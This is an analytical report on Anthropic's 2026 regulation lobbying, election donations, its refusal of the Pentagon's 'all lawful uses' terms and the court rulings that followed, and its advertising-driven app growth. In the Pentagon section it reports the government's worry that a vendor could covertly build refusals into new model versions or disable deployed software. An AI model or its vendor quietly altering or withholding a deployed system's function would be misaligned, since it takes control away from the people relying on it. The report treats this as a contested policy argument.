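In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had repeated the charge despite the reply, and the article described open-source models as well as startups as possible victims. Another critic in the article complained that Amodei was feeding the public's dislike of AI and making business harder for AI companies in general. The two criticisms don't fit together well, because if fear of AI hurts the whole industry, Anthropic would also be hurting itself by using that fear to get rid of competitors.

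In November, people who want stricter AI rules also criticised Anthropic's lobbying. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, said that Anthropic had "lobbied for self-serving regulation" but did not name any such regulation. Its signatories included leaders of groups that want to pause AI development and founders who want to speed it up.

### Whom the rules would bind

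The rules Anthropic supported are poorly suited to keeping small companies out of the market, because the two state laws and the company's own framework all have high size thresholds. The framework measures the computing used to train a model in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed |
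| SB 53 (in force 2026) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Endorsed | Did not openly back it |
| RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Criticised the draft, supported the signed version | Supported the signed version |
| Advanced AI Framework (proposed 2026) | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Wrote it | Proposed an evaluator that cannot block a release |

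Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which puts it far above every threshold. It was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

A rule that applies to every large lab can still favour the biggest. Suppose compliance costs each covered lab $20 million a year. That would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.03% for Anthropic, which has annual revenue of about $68 billion at its third-quarter rate. The rule would put companies that had just crossed the threshold at a disadvantage, and investors might hesitate to fund a startup that was about to cross it, though this is a narrower problem than the one Sacks described.

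His supporters have a better case on open models, which anyone can download. If an agency ordered developers to restrict a model already in use, Anthropic could comply within hours because its models run on computers it controls or rents. A large developer of open models couldn't comply because it has no way to recall downloaded copies, and the framework doesn't exempt such developers.

SB 53 also required little new from Anthropic, because the company already published safety policies and system cards. A company that cared only about profit might also support a law that requires competitors to copy its own practices. The framework would be a greater burden, since its evaluators could publicly contradict Anthropic about how dangerous its models are.

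The framework's section on pre-emption is the strongest evidence against the capture charge, because it is hard to see how the positions in it would help Anthropic's profits. Large companies usually want one national rule in place of fifty state rules, and they want compliance to protect them from lawsuits. But Anthropic asked Congress to leave state law alone unless the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposals, and said that following the federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law.

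Some of Anthropic's other requests would plainly help the company. Anthropic (2026) wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Both would hold back the Chinese labs that compete with Claude on price. Anthropic's stated reasons are about national security and may be sincere, but these policies are stronger evidence of self-interest in its lobbying than its support for SB 53.

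Rivals' opposition to SB 53 doesn't show whether it was designed to hurt them, because they would also oppose a rule that constrained everyone. The trade groups CTA and Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53 while it was a bill, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters.

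By the end of 2025 OpenAI had come to support disclosure rules in New York, and in June 2026 it proposed its own plan for outside evaluation. Anthropic published its framework eight days later, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified the power to block a release as the sharp difference between the two. Large labs seem willing to accept disclosure rules but still disagree about whether to give the government a veto.

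### Money in the 2026 elections

Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. The $40 million total was about five hours of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The terms of both gifts forbid using the money to influence any candidate's election. But Public First Action has sister super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Critics could argue that Anthropic's gifts free other donors' money for those committees. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei himself gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

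The opposing network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm is an investor in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network had raised $140 million by April (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*), and Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*).

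Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in the June Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. WYSU (2026) notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act without attracting the industry's attacks. Neither group got what it paid for, because Bores lost to another supporter of regulation. Lasher rebuked both companies after his win, according to Fortune (2026).

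After New York the networks became more cautious. Sledge found shortly before the November election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Their win rates are therefore a poor measure of influence. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every race they were already certain to win, but that most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. The contested general election race that drew the most AI money was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

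Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which is partly right. But Democrats won control of Congress that year, and most Republicans supported by either network lost, including those backed by Public First. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI boosters. Without knowing the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, we can't tell whether those views caused anyone to lose.

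The public anger was mostly about data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping to fuel Democratic victories. Voters who resent data centres because of their electricity bills do not necessarily want AI models tested for biological weapons risk. The backlash also threatens Anthropic as well as its rivals, because Anthropic rents enormous amounts of computing power in data centres.

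### The cost in Washington

The Trump administration had been cool towards Anthropic since at least September 2025, when Amodei was absent from a White House dinner for the heads of leading technology companies. Kahn reports that White House policymakers disliked the company's endorsement of SB 53. In 2026 the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in June it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

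The S-1 presents this hostility as a business risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of the company's positions on AI regulation and safety. The possible consequences Anthropic lists include investigations, selectively applied rules and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. Anthropic also tells investors that it expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on policy. This is stronger evidence of its commitment than the donations are, because a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to go quiet before selling shares.

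The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is weaker evidence of retaliation. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. OpenAI was subpoenaed even though its president was a major donor to the campaign against strict regulation. The inquiry may cost Anthropic money and take up its managers' time, but there is no sign that the company's lobbying prompted the inquiry.

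The administration also dislikes Anthropic for reasons other than regulation. Before the 2024 election, Amodei compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post and urged friends to vote for Kamala Harris. Anthropic later cut ties with two law firms that had reached settlements with Trump. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, which put it in conflict with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. A lab with the same safety policies but friendlier politics might have had less trouble with the administration.

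### Friendlier governments

State governments have been more receptive, though how much Anthropic influenced their decisions is uncertain. OODA Loop called Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 "a rare and major win" for a bill that much of the industry opposed. But Newsom had already commissioned recommendations from academics and industry experts, and legislators might have passed a disclosure law without Anthropic. The company's clearest success came in 2025, when Congress left state AI laws in place, but many governors, state attorneys general and campaigners had also pushed for that outcome.

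Anthropic's positions look less unusual abroad. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold Anthropic chose for its framework. The act also lets the European Commission have a model withdrawn from the market. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code for following the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Britain signed an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 on using AI in public services, and a similar one with OpenAI five months later. European governments seem willing to work with any leading lab that accepts their rules, and these agreements don't show that Anthropic's safety identity gave it an advantage.

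Good relations abroad also can't fully protect Anthropic from Washington. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that the export-control order came shortly after Amodei's policy essay and required the company to suspend foreign users' access to the two models. A European or Asian government that preferred Claude because it trusted Anthropic would still have lost access to those models.

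## Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's most dangerous dispute with Washington was over a contract. In February 2026 it refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for every lawful purpose. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Officials had told Anthropic the penalty before it answered, so the refusal is good evidence of what the company will risk for a safety commitment.

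### What Anthropic sold and what it withheld

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Open's *The Claude War* describes Anthropic's early partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the military. It also reports that the Pentagon's July 2025 contract with Anthropic was one of four, each worth up to $200 million. The others went to OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

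The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the government mostly did not dispute. Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security users, had looser terms than the commercial product. Agencies could use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or stop a forbidden use. The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a security problem at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

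In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law would protect people less than it seems to.

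The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who would decide how Claude could be used, and about what a future official might want to do with it.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since using the act would imply that Anthropic is essential to national security, while the designation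 would imply that the company endangers it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted his order to federal agencies, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase out Claude. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

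The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. On March 2 Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. The talks continued, however, and on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

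### Why the label could cost more than the contract

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef* (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $19 billion by early March, so the contract would have brought in at most about half a percent of that.

The designation could reach much further, depending on how customers read it. A consulting firm might use Claude on one project for the Pentagon and another for a supermarket. The formal designation would require it to use a different model for the Pentagon project, while Hegseth's post would also require it to stop using Claude for the supermarket or give up its military work. Anthropic told customers on March 5 that only the narrow reading was legally possible, and government lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban. But a cautious company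 could not be sure of that in the first week of March.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, also supply the military. If these companies had followed the post literally, Anthropic could have lost investors, cloud services and chips at once. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that Anthropic might then no longer be viable in the United States.

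Anthropic sued on March 9, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated the damage in a sworn declaration, which The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes at length:

- If customers stopped using Claude only in Pentagon work, Anthropic risked losing hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue.
- If defence contractors and similar customers avoided Anthropic altogether, revenue from them could fall by 50–100%.
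- Across the whole business, allowing for how likely each customer was to take the broad view, the loss could be "multiple billions of dollars".

Rao also worried about investors. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion, but its sales to that point totaled just over $5 billion, so it depended on outside money to train new models. One major investor had told Rao that the Pentagon was contacting the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

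The collapse did not happen, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion was about three times its total sales before the lawsuit. This doesn't prove that Rao exaggerated, because the largest estimate assumed that the government's actions would stand, and Lin blocked them on March 26. When the government cited Anthropic's growth in April and June as evidence that the company had suffered no stigma, Lin gave that evidence little weight for the same reason.

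Fast growth can also hide a loss of two billion dollars, which would be about 3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some loss of Pentagon work is likely, since a parallel designation stayed in force, but the revenue figures can't show how much.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that an AI vendor that disapproves of some lawful operation could build its disapproval into the next version of its model. Training each new version affects what the model will refuse to do, and the military has to accept new versions or fall behind. The Pentagon might not notice the change, because nobody can fully inspect how such a model reaches its answers. The argument does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions, since a soldier whose software fails in combat is in the same danger whatever the vendor's motive was.

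Officials cited two incidents as reasons to distrust Anthropic. Michael said that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Citing media reports in the court record, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software.

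At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) presents the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't know what the tool will do.

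Anthropic replied that it has no back door. Once a model is running on the military's systems, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it and the Pentagon approves it. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the use of Claude in the operation its executive had asked about. Anthropic's lawyer argued that if officials still didn't trust the company, they could simply stop buying from it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help them move to another vendor.

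Under this pressure, the government stopped defending its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The worry about future versions has some merit, since tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, but it applies equally to OpenAI and Google. Unlike them, Anthropic stated openly what it would not allow. A company planning sabotage would have had more reason to sign the contract and say nothing. The government's later conduct also fits badly with a fear of sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

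### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, which is why Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Defence procurement law | 2018 supply-chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
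| Early decision | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused to pause the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Against the government, August 27 | For the government, 2–1, September 25 |

Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. The two prohibitions had been in place for two years without causing distrust, and the threats began only after the disagreement became public. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that the procurement law is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms.

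In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao accepted the argument about training. They wrote that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", and that a vendor's good intentions make no difference under the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should imply deception, like the words around it in the law, and that Congress did not have "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contract in mind. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

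The rulings interpret two different laws, so both can stand, and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower one. But they conflict on the government's motive. Lin found that the government would not have acted as it did without Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority found that Anthropic lost its place because it rejected a contract term.

Claude remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but other agencies and companies may use it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour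 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### How costly the refusal was

The refusal is a stronger costly signal than Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022, because Amodei knew in advance, on February 24, that he was risking the designation as well as the contract. Signing would also have changed little in practice if the Pentagon really had no plans for the two uses. A company that cared only about this year's revenue would probably have signed.

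However, Anthropic probably expected refusing to cost less than the billions in Rao's declaration. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told the Inquirer within a day that Hegseth's declaration was on "incredibly shaky ground", and Anthropic's lawyers may have thought so too. Giving in would also have hurt the company. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company, and employees who had joined for that purpose might have left.

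The commitment was also narrow. In the statement containing Amodei's refusal, Anthropic listed the work Claude was already doing for national security agencies, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It also said it had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That may have been more than the whole Pentagon contract was worth, though cutting off those companies also suited Anthropic because it wants to hold back Chinese competitors.

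The objection to autonomous weapons concerned what Claude could reliably do at the time, so it would weaken as the models improved, unlike the objection to mass surveillance. Anthropic put a large business at risk to keep two specific promises, not to stay out of war.

### Customers, partners and rivals' staff

Business customers were alarmed at first. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic with what it described to the court as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. These customers were reacting to the government's threats, so their behaviour is little evidence of whether they liked the two limits. Anthropic still grew on Ramp that month, and downloads of the Claude app rose.

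Much of the technology industry then supported Anthropic in court, largely out of concern for itself. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations filed a joint brief in Washington. In the California case, trade groups told Lin that their members faced cancelled contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained Claude, and that the government could treat them as it had treated Anthropic. After the September ruling, CCIA, which had joined the Washington brief, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) about the uncertainty facing contractors, a concern that a software company could have without caring about autonomous weapons.

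Microsoft, one of Anthropic's large partners, filed a brief supporting the company, according to the newsletter Wyde. This carried some risk for Microsoft, which sells to the military. Amazon remained an investor and cloud provider, but Thompson writes that it appears to have reported the safeguard bypass that led to the government's June export-control order against Anthropic's models.

Support from rivals' employees is better evidence of agreement with Anthropic, because they had no commercial reason to help it. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, and 38 people from major AI companies told the California court that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. Their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* named OpenAI, Google and xAI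 as candidates to take over Anthropic's government work, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. In a leaked staff message, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone, but Anthropic kept its two prohibitions.

Support for Anthropic had become broad by late April, when outside groups filed fifteen briefs on its side, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The signatories included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services and Catholic theologians. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government.

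## Consumer advertising and the app surge of early 2026

Anthropic began advertising Claude to the general public in the months before its dispute with the Pentagon peaked. Its main market was businesses, which supplied about 80% of its revenue in October 2025, according to Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a Chinese feature on the company. But app downloads respond to a company's reputation much faster than business contracts do, because a consumer can install an app in a minute after seeing an advert or a news story.

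### From "Keep thinking" to the Super Bowl

Anthropic launched its first brand campaign, "Keep thinking", in September 2025. It cost millions of dollars and ran on streaming services, during sports broadcasts, in newspapers and on posters in a dozen cities. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025) describes it as an attempt to present Claude as a safe AI for solving hard problems rather than a replacement for critical thinking. The film included the claim that there had "never been a better time to be a problem solver", but viewers had to infer the message about safety.

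Many viewers couldn't tell what the product was. iSpot, an ad measurement company, tested a 30-second version of the ad on Americans aged 16 to 49. They liked the pictures and the music, but only 46% could recall the brand, against a norm of 62%. The ad made 46% of viewers more likely to consider Claude, which is typical for software, and put off 14%, which is more than usual. One man asked, "Was it coding?" A young woman wanted to know that the model had human monitoring and protection against abuse. The ad didn't mention either, although Anthropic had plenty to say about both.

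Anthropic's next campaign was much easier to follow. The company bought a 60-second slot before the Super Bowl on February 8, 2026 and a 30-second slot during the game. Huxiu put the cost at roughly $10 million. In one ad, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, then recommends a brand of insoles and gives him a discount code. In another, a man asks an AI therapist how to talk to his mother, and the therapist promotes a dating site where he can meet older women. The slogan was originally "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI had announced three weeks earlier that it would test ads in ChatGPT.

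### The promise and Altman's objection

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the reasons for the promise. People tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine. If a user mentions sleeping badly, an assistant with advertisers has a reason to look for something to sell as well as to consider the likely causes, and the user can't tell which reason produced the answer. Anthropic argues that even ads kept apart from the answers would do harm, because they reward a company for keeping people in the app, when the most useful conversation may be short.

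The argument turns a decision about how to make money into a reason to trust the product. To accept it, people only need to believe that Anthropic has no advertisers to please, not that its staff are more honest than OpenAI's. It is also easier to check than most claims about safety, since users would notice if ads appeared.

But the promise cost Anthropic little. At the end of February OpenAI had 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, as 9to5Google reported. Only about 6% of its users were paying subscribers, and OpenAI had to find a way to fund the rest. Anthropic had far fewer free users and earned most of its money from businesses, so a company in its position that cared only about profit might well have made the same promise. Repeating the promise to a Super Bowl audience did make it somewhat harder to break, because going back on it would be embarrassing.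 But Anthropic still allowed for a change, saying that if it ever needs to revisit the policy, "we'll be transparent about our reasons for doing so".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the ads on February 4, after Anthropic had started showing them online. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints his post. Altman said he had laughed at the ads, but that OpenAI's main principle for advertising ruled out exactly what they showed. He also defended advertising as a way to give AI to billions of people who can't pay, and accused Anthropic of serving "an expensive product to rich people", though Claude has a free version.

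Altman was right about OpenAI's stated plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, promised that ads would not influence answers and would appear below them, clearly labeled. It also ruled out ads near sensitive topics such as mental health, including the kind shown in the therapy scene. Anthropic's ads never named ChatGPT, but anyone following the news would have known they meant OpenAI.

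Anthropic's point about incentives doesn't depend on those details. When the tests began on February 9, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said the company would choose ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had responded to before. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but advertising gives it a financial reason to start. Huxiu recalls that in October 2024 Altman himself said the combination of ads and AI unsettled him, and called advertising a last resort. The marketing professor Scott Galloway told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI could not easily rebut the attack because it had already signalled its move towards ads.

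### What the Super Bowl ads achieved

Marketing professionals praised the campaign. Marketing Dive called Claude the only clear winner among the AI advertisers. The student panel in Kellogg School of Management's *2026 Kellogg Super Bowl Ad Review Results* (2026) gave Anthropic an A and OpenAI a C. Mother London, the agency that made the ads, lists a Film Grand Prix at Cannes among the campaign's awards.

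The general public was less warm, at least towards AI ads as a group. System1's *Did AI Kill the Super Bowl Star?* (2026) gave AI ads an average score of 2.1 on a scale from 1.0 to 5.9, compared with 2.7 for all Super Bowl ads. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026) reports that nearly half of the mentions of AI ads were negative in an analysis by Meltwater, which tracks online conversation. Another tracker, PeakMetrics, found that sentiment on X was about 15% positive and 3.5% negative for both Claude and ChatGPT. It suggested that Anthropic's joke may have reached fewer people because viewers had to know about OpenAI's plans to understand it.

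The other companies mostly avoided addressing whether people should trust them. OpenAI's ad was about builders and how anyone could now make things. Microsoft showed Copilot sorting through data. Google showed a mother using Gemini to help her son with moving house, and System1 gave the ad 3.3, well above the average for AI ads. Google may have had the least need to talk about trust, because people already knew its name. Amazon came closest to the subject of AI risk by making fun of it. In its ad, the actor Chris Hemsworth imagined ways Alexa might kill him, which the Kellogg reviewers found a bizarre message for an audience already nervous about AI.

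Many viewers tried Claude, whatever they thought of the ads. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad* quotes CNBC's report of figures from the bank BNP Paribas. After the game, visits to Claude's site rose 6.5%, and its daily users rose 11%, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini. ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT* cites Appfigures estimates that Claude's downloads rose 32%, from 37,400 a day in the three days before the game to 49,200 a day in the three days starting on game day, and that the app climbed from 41st to 7th place in the US App Store.

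A longer window shows a much larger effect. In *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, Ariel (2026) also used Appfigures estimates and found that Claude's downloads in the week of the Super Bowl were 211% higher than in mid-January. Over the same period, ChatGPT's downloads fell 2%, Gemini's 12% and Grok's 15%. The two results are compatible because Claude's downloads had already risen from about 63,000 a day to 116,000 in early February, before the game. Ariel attributes that rise to the preview of the ads on social media. But Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 that week (Fortune, 2026), and some people probably downloaded the app for the new model. Downloads peaked at 225,000 a day on February 17, which Ariel attributes to word of mouth and press coverage.

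Daily revenue from the app, after the app stores' cut, rose from about $270,000 to a peak of $545,000. If the ads caused the whole increase and it lasted, they would have earned back $10 million in a little over five weeks, ignoring the cost of serving the new users. Even the peak rate amounts to only about $200 million a year, around 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in early March, though this excludes people who subscribed on the website.

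### The weekend of the Pentagon break

The second surge began on Friday, February 27, when the Trump administration cut off Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. By Saturday Claude was the top free iPhone app in the United States, and on Monday it led across all phone systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives daily US estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower:

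| Change from the day before | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday February 27 | +37% | +14% |
| Downloads, Saturday February 28 | +51% | −13% |
| Daily users, Saturday February 28 | +5% | −13% |
| Daily users, Sunday March 1 | +8% | −5% |

Some of the new users also paid. Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday.

The most widely repeated figure was a 295% jump from Friday to Saturday in the number of Americans who deleted ChatGPT. That is almost four times as many people, but it doesn't measure the share of users who left. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, a 295% jump means that about four do, and 996 keep it. The fall in daily users also overstates the damage, because fewer people may open ChatGPT on a Saturday than on a working Friday. Lee's comparison with the previous week shows a drop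 of only 2%. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on Monday.

The QuitGPT boycott campaign grew rapidly at the same time, but its numbers are hard to interpret. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported on March 2 that more than 1.5 million people had "taken action", which could mean sharing a message. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported the campaign's next total, 2.5 million, which still included people who had only posted about the boycott. MediaPost cites the campaign's claim that 1.5 million of these people had cancelled paid subscriptions. If so, OpenAI lost about 3% of its subscribers. A later essay by psstpsst, in *Raving Against the Machine*, says that more than four million people cancelled, but the earlier totals suggest that this number also includes people who took part without cancelling.

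OpenAI evidently took the anger seriously. Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and promised to amend the contract to bar the government from using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens (eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reproduces the post).

### How much of the gain lasted

Lee's figures end on March 3 and Ariel's in mid-February, so they measure how many people tried Claude, not how many still used it in the autumn. The first surge seems to have begun fading before the second started. Claude was 7th in the App Store just after the Super Bowl, but Lee writes that it climbed more than 20 places between February 22 and the following weekend, when it reached first. It must therefore have fallen out of the top 20 by February 22, unless the two analytics companies used different charts. Ariel still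 put downloads above 200,000 a day at around that time.

Payment records are better evidence of commitment. Powered by AI's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that Claude gained paying customers in record numbers between January and February, and that former customers also returned in record numbers. The data come from Indagari, which analyses the card transactions of about 28 million US consumers. Anthropic told TechCrunch that paid subscriptions had more than doubled in 2026. Most new subscribers chose the cheapest paid plan, at $20 a month.

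EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) places the steepest rise in late January and February. Much of it therefore came before Amodei's public refusal on February 26. The article also attributes some of the growth to new products such as Claude Code and Cowork. On March 2, Anthropic gave people practical reasons to stay by making Claude's memory of past conversations free and simplifying the transfer of a history from ChatGPT, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported.

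ChatGPT still had a far larger audience than Claude. Lee puts its mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, and ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* gives it 250.5 million daily mobile users, which would give Claude about four million. Claude's percentage growth looked so impressive because it started from a much smaller base. After the Super Bowl, Claude's daily users grew 11% and ChatGPT's 2.7%, but ChatGPT would have gained about 15 times as many people if its audience was 60 times as large.

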